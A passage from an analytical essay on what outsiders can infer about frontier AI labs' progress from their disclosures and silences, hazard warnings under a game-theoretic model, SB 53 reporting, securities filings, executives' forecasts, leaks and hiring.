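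Part of the drop in the average since 2024 may come from the index's new questions and the addition of companies such as xAI and DeepSeek. But most of the companies in both editions also scored lower than before. OpenAI lost 14 points, Meta 29, Mistral 37 and Anthropic 5. Some companies had stopped publishing certain information. In 2024, AI21 Labs disclosed how much computing it used for training, but in 2025 it didn't. It presumably still knows the figure, so Dye's explanation doesn't apply. Even so, AI21 Labs was one of the three most open companies in the index, and the omission is a poor reason to suspect it of hiding anything alarming.

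In a similar study, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) broke eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and searched for public evidence that each of 16 companies had kept its promises. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. On protecting model weights, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

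A zero here means the researchers found no public evidence. A company with excellent security may keep the details secret to avoid helping attackers. Suppose a company that protects its weights well publishes convincing evidence of this with probability 0.3, and one that protects them badly does so with probability 0.1. Silence then has a likelihood ratio of 0.7/0.9, or 0.78, and should lower a 50% estimate that the company's security is good to only 44%. Some of the companies also develop few models of their own, so they have few weights to protect.

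The companies promised to report publicly on their models' abilities and risks, so a failure to find any reports is much better evidence of a broken promise than it would be for a commitment that didn't require publishing.

OpenAI did best in the study of commitments, which used evidence up to the end of 2024. But in the 2025 transparency index, it came second to last among the six companies the index had followed since 2023. The two studies covered different questions at different times. A company's general reputation for openness is therefore little help in interpreting its silence on a particular subject.

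### Warning the public when a rival is listening

Verrecchia's labs all pay the same price for disclosure. Ding, a finance researcher at Renmin University of China, published a model in November 2026 in which labs that are further ahead have more to lose. It has four steps:

1. A lab learns whether it has reached an advanced stage of research, whether its tests have produced verifiable evidence of a hazard, and how much it would cost to report that evidence.
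2. If it has such evidence, it either issues a public warning or stays silent. A lab without evidence can only stay silent.
3. A warning lets outsiders defend themselves, for instance by fixing vulnerable software.
4. A rival sees the warning or the silence and decides whether to speed up its own research, perhaps by bringing forward a training run.

The warning proves that the hazard is real but doesn't directly show how advanced the lab is. The rival can still infer that the lab is more likely to be advanced, because advanced projects produce dangerous findings more often. In Ding's numerical example, 70% of labs with a hazard finding are advanced, compared with 10% of labs without one.

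Speeding up is worth 10 to the rival if the lab is advanced and nothing otherwise. Either way, the rival loses 3 by speeding up, or 6 if a warning has confirmed the hazard, because rushing is then more dangerous. After a warning, the rival therefore gains on average from speeding up only if the chance that the lab is advanced is above 60%.

The lab gets a benefit b from warning, which Ding sets at 4 in one version of the example. It also loses something by reporting, an amount equally likely to be anything from 0 to 12. If the rival speeds up, an advanced lab loses 3, because it has a valuable lead to protect, and any other lab loses 1.

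If the rival never reacted to warnings, every lab with a hazard finding and a reporting cost below 4 would warn. Then 70% of warnings would come from advanced labs, and the rival would do better by speeding up. If the rival always sped up after a warning, an advanced lab would warn only if its reporting cost was below 4 − 3 = 1, and any other lab only if it was below 4 − 1 = 3. Then only 44% of warnings would come from advanced labs, and the rival would lose by speeding up.

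The only stable outcome lies in between, with the rival speeding up after 60.61% of warnings. The limit for an advanced lab is then 4 − 3 × 0.6061, or 2.18, and 18.18% of these labs have costs low enough to warn. For the others it is 4 − 0.6061, or 3.39, and 28.28% of them warn. Among 1,000 labs with a hazard finding, the numbers would be:

| | Advanced labs | Other labs | Share that are advanced |
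|---|---|---|---|
| All with a hazard finding | 700 | 300 | 70% |
| Those that warn | 127 | 85 | 60% |
| Those that stay silent | 573 | 215 | 73% |

A lab that issues a voluntary warning therefore has a 60% probability of being advanced. If reporting were compulsory, the probability would be 70%. Advanced labs withhold their findings more often than other labs do, so a sensible rival infers less progress from a voluntary warning than from a compulsory one.

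In Ding's example, a silent lab is probably not advanced. Only 20% of labs have found a hazard, and 22% of all labs are advanced. A warning raises the probability that a lab is advanced from 22% to 60%, while silence lowers it to about 20%, because most silent labs have found nothing. Silence suggests progress only to someone who already knows, perhaps from a leak, that the lab has found a hazard, and even then it should raise that person's estimate only from 70% to 73%.

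The 60% is also the rival's break-even point, so it doesn't change when warnings become a little more rewarding. If a government paid labs more to report, more labs of both kinds would warn, and the rival would speed up more often until some of the advanced ones fell silent again. An observer who looked only at which labs warned would see no change, even though the race had sped up. With b at 7 instead of 4, the rival speeds up after every warning, and in Ding's example the warnings now make an accident slightly more likely than if nobody could warn.

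### How far the model applies to real labs

Ding chose all these numbers to illustrate the argument rather than taking them from data, and the 18% and 28% depend heavily on that choice. The benefit of 4, for example, consists of an outside reward worth 3.25 and 0.75 from making an accident less likely. Without the outside reward, about 3% of advanced labs and 5% of other labs with a finding would warn. Advanced labs still withhold more under many other choices of numbers, but this result depends on certain assumptions.

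One assumption is that the warning contains no direct information about the lab's progress. But Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview came with test scores, so OpenAI didn't have to infer from the warning alone that Anthropic had a strong model. Ding acknowledges this, and says that public records can't show whether the announcement changed OpenAI's release plans. Soon afterwards, OpenAI expanded a programme that gives vetted users access to its models for cyber defence. But the programme had been running since February, and helping defenders is different from racing to build a stronger model.

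The model also assumes that the rival can still catch up. If an advanced lab's lead is too large to close, learning about it discourages the rival, because speeding up would probably be wasted effort. Advanced labs then have an extra reason to warn, and the result reverses. Suppose, using made-up rates, that 30% of advanced labs with a hazard finding issued warnings and 20% of the others did. A warning would then imply a 78% probability of advanced progress, up from 70% under compulsory reporting. This makes the model hard to use, because an outsider who doesn't know how far ahead a lab is can't easily tell which version applies.

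The model also leaves out any extra benefit an advanced lab gets from being recognised as advanced. A lab that is about to sell shares may want investors to notice its progress even if rivals notice too. Ding cites research on company earnings forecasts in which firms with better long-term prospects have more reason to publish them, despite the competition this attracts. If AI labs are like those firms, voluntary warnings could come disproportionately from labs that are ahead. I don't expect either effect to be constant, since a lab's need for money and its fear of rivals change from year to year.

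### A rival that acted on a rumour

In September 2026, OpenAI changed its plans after hearing rumours of someone else's progress. According to the company's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), its researchers heard on 1 September that somebody had solved two of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous questions in mathematics that each carry a $1 million prize. They set a new internal model to work on all the open ones. OpenAI reports that a group of about 10,000 AI agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem about 88 hours after the effort began. That problem asks whether the standard equations of fluid flow can break down and produce infinite speeds. OpenAI estimated that a customer would have paid $15 million for a similar effort, according to Live Science's *'Why would you ruin your career?'*.

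OpenAI had reacted to an exaggerated rumour. It later realised that the rumour concerned Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic. They had solved a version of a related problem, the Euler equations, which leave out the fluid's viscosity. OpenAI learned this only when it contacted them on 6 September, after finishing its own proof. Buckmaster said the work was a personal collaboration, not an Anthropic project.

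Sam Altman wrote on X, "We were curious if ours could do it too." This is good evidence that news of progress can prompt a rival to act, but the rumour wasn't the only cause. OpenAI had started training the new model on 28 August and says that the model's sudden improvement also inspired the effort, so it might well have tried the same problems a few weeks later without the rumour. Spending a few days on mathematics is also a much smaller decision than bringing forward a training run, and the rumour contained no warning of a hazard. The episode supports only the part of Ding's model about how a rival responds to signs of progress.

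What else OpenAI knew is disputed. Buckmaster and Alpöge had used smooth forcing, in which a smooth outside force pushes the fluid. Two Spanish mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, had developed the method, and Buckmaster said almost nobody else was working on it. He became suspicious when he heard that OpenAI's proof also used a force. He had been putting drafts into Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and said he got no answer when he asked whether the company had trained its model on them. He also said he did not know whether OpenAI had used his data and was not accusing anyone.

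OpenAI says neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before it became public. It first acknowledged that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products might have helped to improve its models, but called this unlikely. Smithsonian Magazine's *AI May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize* reported that the company later said Buckmaster's Codex prompts from the previous two months could not have influenced the system. OpenAI also says that the proofs differ significantly and that its agents solved the Euler problem without an outside force. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* described the method of the Navier–Stokes proof as similar to the pair's.

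The use of a force is weaker evidence of copying than it first seems. The official statement of the problem has four versions, two of which allow a force, and OpenAI says it gave all four to different groups of agents. The agents could also read a stored copy of the internet, which may well have included Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's earlier papers. A group working independently with those resources could plausibly have arrived at a similar method. But outsiders can't check what went into the model's training, so they can't settle whether copying occurred. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) raised the wider worry of whether researchers can safely use the labs' tools for unpublished work.

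The two sides also disagree about credit. Buckmaster says Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's mathematics research, wanted Alpöge removed as an author. Bubeck denies this but has apologised for one remark, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit*.

The mathematician Terence Tao warned that researchers may now stop sharing promising ideas, because even a rumour of one can set off a huge AI effort to reach the result first. If he is right, outsiders will be able to infer as little from mathematicians' silence as they can from the NSA's.

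### Reports that labs have to make

Compulsory reporting reduces the selection in Ding's model because a lab can no longer choose to stay silent after seeing its result. If every lab in the example had to publish any hazard finding, a lab that reported one would have a 70% chance of having made advanced progress, compared with only 10% for a lab that didn't. Silence would be much more informative than it is under voluntary reporting, because it would mean the lab had found nothing.

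California's frontier AI law, SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and the results of their catastrophic risk assessments. They must also send the state summaries of any assessments of the risk from using their models internally. These summaries can cover unreleased models, which a lab may use for months before selling them. Reports that come with a release are often too late for this purpose, and some come even later. Pistillo and Stix (2024) point out in *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing* that OpenAI published its GPT-4o system card in August 2024, almost three months after the model came out. They propose that labs tell government AI safety institutes about early signs of dangerous abilities as soon as internal tests find them.

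The public can't read the internal-use summaries, which, as ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) notes, go privately to government. According to the text of the law on Counsel Stack, they go to California's Office of Emergency Services, which has to set up a confidential way of submitting them. The law limits access to staff with a specific need to know and exempts the summaries from public-records requests. A state official may therefore learn a good deal about an internal model from summaries that investors, reporters and rival labs can't see.

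That secrecy has a safety benefit in Ding's model, because a rival can't react to a report it never sees. Ding considers a voluntary confidential channel that reaches fewer defenders than a public warning. Adding this channel to the example raises the share of advanced labs that report a hazard, publicly or privately, from 18% to 31%. The rival speeds up after only 8% of public warnings, down from 61%. However, people outside the channel have less evidence of a lab's progress.

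Labs can still be selective under SB 53. A lab that hasn't assessed a particular risk has no assessment to summarise, so Dye's problem returns at an earlier stage. Ding likewise notes that compulsory reporting may change which tests companies choose to run. The law limits this somewhat by holding developers to their own published frameworks, so a lab that has promised a test can't quietly skip it. But the lab also writes the summary, and officials need a way to check it. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment, argues that California still needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation.

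*Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, reproduced on Public.Law, also lets developers remove information from the documents they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. A developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and must keep the full version for five years. A labelled gap is more useful than ordinary silence, because readers at least know that the lab has something it isn't publishing. The same is true of redactions in reports by METR, an independent evaluator. However, a label such as "trade secret" reveals little about whether the missing passage would be alarming.

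Other governments have adopted similar rules. New York and Illinois now have laws on safety frameworks and incident reports. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares these laws with California's. The European Union's AI Act requires a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a general-purpose model has reached, or will reach, its threshold for "high impact capabilities".

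Officials who hold confidential reports could help outsiders interpret public warnings by publishing the overall share of hazard findings that labs announce, without exposing any single lab. Ding recommends comparing voluntary warnings with compulsory records held by an oversight body. In the example with b at 4, that comparison would show that labs had publicly announced only 212 of every 1,000 hazard findings.

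## How much do public statements and leaks tell?

The reports that SB 53 requires on internal models go to officials in confidence, so the public mostly has to rely on what labs choose to say and what their employees leak. A lab's statements range from jokes on social media to the documents it files before selling shares. One rough way to rank them is by how much a false statement would hurt the speaker.

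| Kind of statement | What a false one could cost |
|---|---|
| Joke or hint online | Almost nothing, since the speaker can say it was never serious |
| Answer in an interview | Some embarrassment, if anybody checks |
| Forecast with a date | Some reputation once the date passes, unless the wording is loose |
| System card or technical report | Contradiction by outside testers or the lab's own staff, and in California possibly a fine |
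| Securities filing | Lawsuits by people who bought shares, and prosecution for deliberate lies |

The ranking only helps with statements specific enough to be false. A chief executive risks nothing by calling progress astonishing, even in a securities filing.

In September 2023, Sam Altman wrote in a Reddit comment that OpenAI had achieved AGI "internally". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work. An anonymous account known for leaks about OpenAI had made the same claim about a week earlier. Altman soon edited his comment to say that he was joking and that nobody would announce AGI that way. The remark has a likelihood ratio of about 1, because he was about as likely to make the joke with a breakthrough to hide as without one. If anything, a real breakthrough would have made him more careful. Some people took the joke more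 seriously two months later, when OpenAI's board dismissed him and rumours spread about a project called Q*, but it was still no better as evidence.

### Which way a lab would want to mislead

Labs want to impress investors, recruits and customers without alarming regulators, the public or rivals, so their statements may overstate or understate their capabilities. Readers often don't know which way a statement is biased or by how much. Suppose a lab overstates its gains by 20% when it has investors in mind and understates them by 20% when it has regulators in mind. A reader who sees a claimed gain of 12 points but doesn't know which audience the lab had in mind can't tell whether the real gain was 10 points or 15.

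Both pressures can affect the same document. Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) argued that the company played down the danger of its technology to sound like a normal business. He also concluded that its core business plan was to use AI to build better AI. If he is right, the filing might understate the technology's danger and overstate its capability.

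Some researchers have studied companies that exaggerate their use of AI. Wen and Guo (2026), in *Detecting Corporate AI-Washing via Cross-Modal Semantic Inconsistency Learning*, cite one study in which inflated claims clustered just before companies issued shares, and another in which about 11% of quarterly observations of American public companies showed a large gap between talk about AI and investment in it. Their own system compares Chinese companies' annual reports, images and earnings calls with evidence that is harder to fake, such as patents, hiring and computing equipment.

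To find suspicious cases, Wen and Guo first looked for companies that talked a lot about AI but invested little in it. This method would not work well on frontier labs. They invest enormous sums whether or not they exaggerate what their models can do, so the filter would flag none of them. A better way to check whether their leaders exaggerate is to compare their dated forecasts with what happened.

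### Amodei's forecast about code

Dario Amodei made the best-known forecast of this kind on 10 March 2025, at an event recorded in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025). He described a world where "AI is writing 90 percent of the code" and said, "I think we'll be there in three to six months". He added that in twelve months "we may be in a world" where AI writes "essentially all of the code".

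Press reports changed the prediction. Entrepreneur dropped the "may" and reported that AI "will write all code" within a year. Fortune (2026) later gave the window for the 90% as six to nine months, which would have moved the deadline from September to December 2025.

Amodei didn't specify whose code he meant, but his forecast was clearly wrong if he meant all software. *Who is using AI to code?* estimated from open-source projects that AI wrote 30.1% of American programmers' Python functions by December 2024, and Fortune put the figure for most businesses at 20% to 40% in January 2026. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found traces of AI in only 17% of proposed changes to open-source AI projects by mid-2026. That figure is a minimum, so it doesn't show that the use of AI had fallen. Many coding tools work under the programmer's own name and leave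 no mark, as *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) describes.

The more charitable reading is that Amodei meant Anthropic's own code. Several people have given figures for that:

| Period | Source | AI's share of code at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Before February 2025 | Anthropic, looking back | Low single digits |
| September 2025 | Amodei | "70, 80, 90%" |
| October 2025 | Amodei | 90%, then "on many teams" |
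| October 2025 | Redwood Research | About 50% |
| January 2026 | Boris Cherny, head of Claude Code | "Pretty much 100%" |
| May 2026 | Anthropic | More than 80% |

Some of the disagreement is about what to count. The first and last figures come from a report Anthropic published in June 2026, and The State of AI notes that they cover code merged into the company's production codebase. According to Tokenfeed, Anthropic's leaders put the share above 90% if scripts and experimental work count too. Cherny may have been using that broader count when he gave the figure Fortune reported. If not, the number he gave in January was higher than the company could support in May.

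Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* examined the claim a little over seven months after the forecast, partly by talking privately with employees. It found that AI wrote about 90% of merged code on a minority of teams, but only about half across the company. Amodei had just told an interviewer that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic. He qualified this when the interviewer pressed him, but many journalists reported only the first answer. Redwood Research concluded that people shouldn't trust Amodei's off-the-cuff statements much, but could believe precise claims in Anthropic's system cards, because more people check those.

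Redwood Research also scored the forecast. It assumed that Amodei's middle estimate was about four and a half months, which implies roughly a 65% chance of reaching 90% within six months and a 35% chance of missing it. The post's author claims to have beaten him by a little over one bit. One bit means giving twice as much probability to what happened, so the author would have put the chance of a miss at a little over 70%. However, the author had predicted a miss without stating a probability beforehand, which weakens the comparison.

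Redwood Research then guessed that the share would reach 90% between 9 and 15 months after the original forecast. In the fourteenth month Anthropic reported "more than 80%", so even this sceptical guess may have been slightly too optimistic. Amodei was wrong about the date but right that the share was about to rise very quickly. Tripling his timescale would have come much closer than ignoring him, but one forecast isn't enough to show that tripling is the right correction in general.

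It is also unclear how much the share of code written by AI matters. If an engineer writes 100 lines a day and an AI adds 900 lines of little value, the AI writes 90% of the code and hardly anything else changes. Redwood Research guessed that a 90% share would less than double engineers' productivity. A reader replied that engineers at a good company check what they merge, and expected at least a fourfold gain. By spring 2026 Anthropic's engineers were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, but the company conceded that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, as HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor* reports.

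Another forecast Amodei made at the same event was more accurate. He said Anthropic's models might reach ASL-3 that year. At that level, Anthropic's policy requires stronger protection against theft and misuse in weapons development. Anthropic applied those protections to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 because it couldn't rule out that the model needed them. This forecast was easier to get right, since Amodei had seen the test results and his own company would make the decision.

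A fair record of lab leaders' forecasts would need to include all their dated claims, even the dull ones. Scorers would need to choose a measure before the deadline and compare each leader's forecasts with a simple rule, such as assuming that the recent trend will continue. Leaders' own summaries are too generous. Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the technology had advanced about as he expected, "plus or minus a year or two", which is a large margin for a forecast of three to six months. In January 2026 he predicted that AI might do most or all of software engineers' work within six to twelve months. That period ends in January 2027, but people will probably argue about this forecast too, because he gave no measure.

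### Google DeepMind's two accounts

Within about six weeks, Google DeepMind gave two accounts of how much AI was speeding up its research. In the first, which Decrypt covered in October 2026, the lab said it had found no significant speed-up in its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal index of capability was rising at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Its new model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the lab attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

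The second account came from Koray Kavukcuoglu, the lab's chief, in an interview published on 29 November. He said recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, was a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

These accounts are compatible if AI is doing more of the work while the work gets harder. Suppose a lab's researchers made 10 units of progress last year. This year the problems are harder, so the researchers make only 7 units themselves, and AI adds 3. AI accounts for 30% of this year's progress, which is surely a major factor, but the lab is moving no faster than last year.

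Kavukcuoglu also credited AI with a faster launch schedule, but a lab can release more variants of a model without improving its best one any faster. Google released four versions of Gemini 4 between 13 October and 18 November, and Faisal (2026), in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, notes that they offered different trade-offs between speed and depth. Kavukcuoglu did not claim that the process runs without people, so the interview is also consistent with the 88%.

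The lab's accounts still differ somewhat on the causes. In October it attributed Argon's high score to compute and investment, and in November its chief gave AI much of the credit for the Gemini 4 models in general. Kavukcuoglu may have had newer results, or he may have given a more exciting answer in the *Financial Times* interview than suited a technical report. The October account deserves more weight on whether progress had sped up because it used a defined measure, though the measure is internal and outsiders can't check it. If Google published the index scores of the later Gemini 4 models, readers could see whether the trend had steepened since October.

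### What securities law adds to a statement

Anthropic made a more striking claim about its own progress in its S-1, the registration statement a company files with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to sell shares to the American public for the first time. It filed the S-1 on 26 October 2026 and amended it several times. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compared three versions of a paragraph about a threshold in the company's safety policy.

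Anthropic meets the threshold for AI that speeds up AI research if a year brings as much progress as two years would have at the baseline rate, automated research plausibly explains a substantial part of the increase, and further acceleration seems likely. The policy applies if Anthropic observes such a doubling or expects one. On 2 November the company wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it said it had done so, citing its overall pace of progress and its expectations for future models, not anything it had seen in current ones.

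The law gives Anthropic good reason to be honest about this. Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy shares can sue over a false or misleading statement of an important fact in the registration statement without proving that the company meant to deceive. A claim about expectations is partly an opinion. Under the Supreme Court's *Omnicare* decision (2015), a company can be liable for an opinion it does not sincerely hold, or for leaving out facts about the opinion's basis that investors would need. It isn't liable merely because an honest opinion turns out to be wrong.

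The filing is therefore strong evidence that Anthropic's leaders expected the doubling, and weaker evidence that it will happen. The SEC does not check the forecast for investors, and the cover of Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard notice that no regulator has judged the filing's accuracy.

Warnings in a filing are usually less informative than claims like this. The State of AI correctly argues that talking about existential risk used to have little downside for Anthropic and even helped its brand, whereas such warnings carry legal liability in a prospectus. But shareholders sue over dangers that a company left out, and hardly ever over a warning that never came true. Lawyers therefore include almost everything, as ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) illustrates.

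Anthropic's S-1 warns that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Suppose the company's lawyers would include this warning with probability 0.95 if its leaders thought the danger serious and 0.8 if they thought it remote. The likelihood ratio is then only about 1.2. Amodei's public statements over many years are better evidence of what he believes about extinction than this warning is.

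Changes between drafts can tell readers more, because somebody had a reason to make them. In October Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. A week later it added that it had "in the past not identified" one until afterwards. American courts have ruled that a company can mislead investors by describing a risk as hypothetical when it has already happened, so Anthropic's lawyers had good reason to make this correction. Anthropic also had little apparent reason to make such an unflattering admission if it weren't true.

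But readers can also read too much into an edit. On 10 November Anthropic removed a sentence saying that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. The new wording made that sentence largely unnecessary, because it said that the decision did not depend on current models. The deletion therefore need not mean that a current model exceeded the threshold. The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before, said that Anthropic did not think this model met the threshold, though it called the assessment uncertain.

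The timing of the announcement is hard to interpret because either of two motives would have led Anthropic to update the filing before its share sale. The prospect of faster progress may have appealed to investors. Alternatively, if the company had privately decided it had met the threshold, selling shares with the old wording would have been a large legal risk. The sale raised a record $81.3 billion, and trading began on 19 November, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom, which counts against a publicity stunt, but only slightly, because the law restricts how companies promote themselves outside the prospectus before a share sale.

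Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected, or when. It also kept some of its forecasts out of an external evaluator's published assessment, saying that confidential details could help other developers. Investors therefore had a sincere conclusion from a well-informed company, but not enough of its reasoning to judge whether the conclusion was correct.

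### The leaks about a slowdown

Leaks don't fit neatly into the ranking because the employee, rather than the company, usually takes the risk. An employee who could lose a job by talking probably has a reason to think the information matters. Employees also tend to know much more about their own project than about the rest of the lab, which became important in November 2024.

That month The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, codenamed Orion, improved less on GPT-4 than GPT-4 had on GPT-3. Bloomberg described disappointing results at Google and delays at Anthropic. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had left the company, told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pre-training had levelled off. Pre-training is the first stage of building a language model, the same next-word prediction that produced GPT-2. Many commentators concluded that AI progress was hitting a wall.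 Altman responded on X, "there is no wall", but this was very weak evidence because he would have wanted people to believe it whether or not it was true.

The leaks about Orion seem to have been accurate. OpenAI released Orion in February 2025 as GPT-4.5, then its largest model, and it did worse at competition mathematics than the company's smaller reasoning models. Reasoning models learn to work through a problem at length before answering, through further training on problems whose answers a computer can check.

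The conclusion about AI in general was wrong, because labs were already improving their models in this other way. In December 2024, about six weeks after the first reports, OpenAI announced a reasoning model called o3. It said o3 had solved 25% of the problems in FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics test on which no earlier model had scored above 2%. On ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, o3 scored up to 87.5%, compared with about 5% for GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model earlier that year. The version of o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 solved only about 10% of the FrontierMath problems when Epoch AI tested it, but that was still several times the old record. By July, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and the mathematical proofs of 2026 came less than two years after the first reports.

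Readers in November 2024 could have avoided much of this mistake. Suppose someone thought there was a 30% chance that progress in general was about to stall. Disappointing pre-training results would be very likely in that case, say with probability 0.9, and fairly likely, say 0.5, if gains from pre-training were running out but another method was taking over. The likelihood ratio is 1.8, which raises the estimate to 44%. But in September OpenAI had released o1-preview, an early reasoning model with large gains in mathematics and coding. If such gains were only 0.4 times as likely before a general stall as otherwise, the estimate falls to 24%, below the original 30%.

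The original articles mentioned the new method. The Information described a change of strategy at OpenAI, and Reuters wrote about labs looking for a different path to better models. Many people who repeated the story left out this qualification, as happened with Amodei's "may".

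## What do hiring and departures reveal?

Hiring and departures are often better evidence than public statements. Altman could say "there is no wall" for free, but a lab that hires thousands of people has to pay them, and an employee who resigns gives up a salary. Still, hiring and departures are mostly evidence of what a lab plans and how it behaves, and only occasionally of what its models can do.

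A job advertisement is a good sign that a lab plans some line of work, since a lab has little reason to interview robotics engineers unless it intends to build robots. But the advertisement is almost no evidence that the work is succeeding, because labs advertise for more people both when a project is going well and when it is stuck.

Observers also need to know how old an advertisement is. FirstIn's *OpenAI hiring trends*, which tracks the company's job listings, counted 749 open roles in 33 teams on 21 August 2026. One advertisement, for an alignment researcher, was already two years old when OpenAI slowed its development that month, citing security and alignment. An observer who didn't know its age might have taken it for a response. Another, for a researcher in robustness and safety training, had been up for more than three years. FirstIn suggests that a role stays open for months because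 the standard is high, the pay is wrong or nobody accepts. A company may also leave some listings up because it uses them to hire many people. Listings that disappear are also hard to interpret, because the tracker puts jobs that OpenAI filled and jobs that it cancelled in the same category.

### Would a lab with AI engineers still hire people?

A lab can have AI that does engineering and still hire engineers. AI can do part of a job, and the effect on hiring then depends on how much more work the lab wants once the work gets cheaper. Sceptics often argue that continued hiring rules out such AI, which would be a good argument if AI did either the whole job or none of it.

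Two things are substitutes if a lower price for one reduces demand for the other, and complements if it raises that demand. AI that writes code is a substitute for the hours engineers spend writing it, but it can be a complement to the hours they spend deciding what to build and checking the result.

Suppose a software project takes 100 hours of an engineer's time, 80 for writing code and 20 for planning and checking. At $100 an hour it costs $10,000, and at that price a lab does 10 projects a year, which takes 1,000 hours. AI then takes over the coding at negligible cost, so a project takes 20 hours of engineer time and costs $2,000. If the lab now wants 50 projects a year, it needs the same 1,000 hours as before. If it wants 80, it needs 1,600 hours, 60% more than before, even though AI does four-fifths of the work. If it wants only 30, it needs 600 hours and can shrink its staff.

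The more of the work AI does, the more projects a lab has to want before it needs more engineers. If AI did 95 of the 100 hours, the lab would need more engineers only if it wanted more than 200 projects. If AI did all 100, the lab wouldn't need more engineers however many projects it wanted. Labs in a race probably want to do many projects, but many of these need scarce compute as well as code, which limits how many a lab can run however little work the code takes.

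Anthropic's workforce grew from about 940 at the end of 2024 to about 5,300 in September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). By May 2026, as mentioned earlier, AI was writing more than 80% of its merged code. A lab can therefore keep recruiting even when its coding is heavily automated. The growth doesn't prove that Anthropic needed more engineers, because the total includes salespeople and lawyers.

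Revenue per employee at Anthropic also rose, from $1.4 million to $6.6 million in a year. Fried (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus*, notes that the new figure is only slightly below Nvidia's. A company whose product suddenly became popular would see the same rise without automating anything, so the increase doesn't measure how much AI helps the staff.

OpenAI's hiring plans are similarly ambiguous. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly plans to double its workforce to 8,000 employees* (2026) describes a plan to grow from 4,500 employees by the end of 2026 and mentions engineering, research and sales. The Decoder's *OpenAI plans to nearly double its workforce by 2026* links much of this growth to a product that OpenAI's staff have to integrate into each customer's systems. Outside the labs, job advertisements for software engineers on Indeed rose 11% in a year, faster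 than job advertisements overall, according to the local news outlet KION. This fits the idea that coding tools complement engineers, although larger software budgets would have had the same effect.

A hiring slowdown wouldn't be conclusive either, since a lab might hire more slowly to save money or because it can't train new staff fast enough.

Hiring reveals something about what a lab's leaders expect. A new engineer takes months to become useful and usually earns shares over several years, so recruiting one is a poor investment for a lab that expects AI to do the entire job by next summer. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 10% chance that a lab already has AI that can do all its engineers' work. Suppose also that a lab without such AI would advertise for engineers with probability 0.95, and that a lab with it would still advertise with probability 0.5, perhaps because the AI is too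 expensive to use widely or managers don't trust it yet. Seeing advertisements should then lower the observer's estimate to between 5% and 6%. If the observer were instead estimating the chance that the lab has AI that can do 80% of the work, the two probabilities would be nearly equal, so the advertisements should hardly change the estimate.

Mowshowitz emphasises a claim in Anthropic's share filing that the company will lose to its rivals unless it gets AI to improve AI. Anthropic can consistently believe this while hiring people as fast as it can, because it may need them to make AI capable of that.

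### Meta's pay offers

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4, which disappointed many developers. That summer Meta set out to hire its rivals' best researchers. Altman said in June that Meta had offered some OpenAI employees signing bonuses of $100 million. He had an interest in making Meta look desperate, and Andrew Bosworth, Meta's technology chief, replied that only a few people in senior roles were getting offers like that. The *New York Times* later reported a package of about $250 million over four years for Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher.

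Such an offer can make sense for a company with no secret breakthrough. It comes to about $62 million a year, and Meta put roughly $70 billion into capital investment in 2025, much of it for AI. If a researcher made that investment 0.1% more productive, the gain would be worth about $70 million a year. Skilled researchers and computers make each other more productive, so companies that spend more on computers should be willing to pay more for the few people who know how to use them best.

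The offers were therefore good evidence that Meta thought a few people could make a large difference. They were also some evidence that Meta did not expect AI to replace those people soon, since it offered to pay them for four years.

It is less clear whether the offers showed that Meta was behind. A lab that is behind has to pay a lot to recruit from the leaders, whose staff hold shares they expect to rise. But a leading lab also has to pay a lot to keep its staff when a rival is bidding for them, so observers can't identify the leader from high pay alone. The direction in which people were moving was better evidence, and Llama 4's reception was better still.

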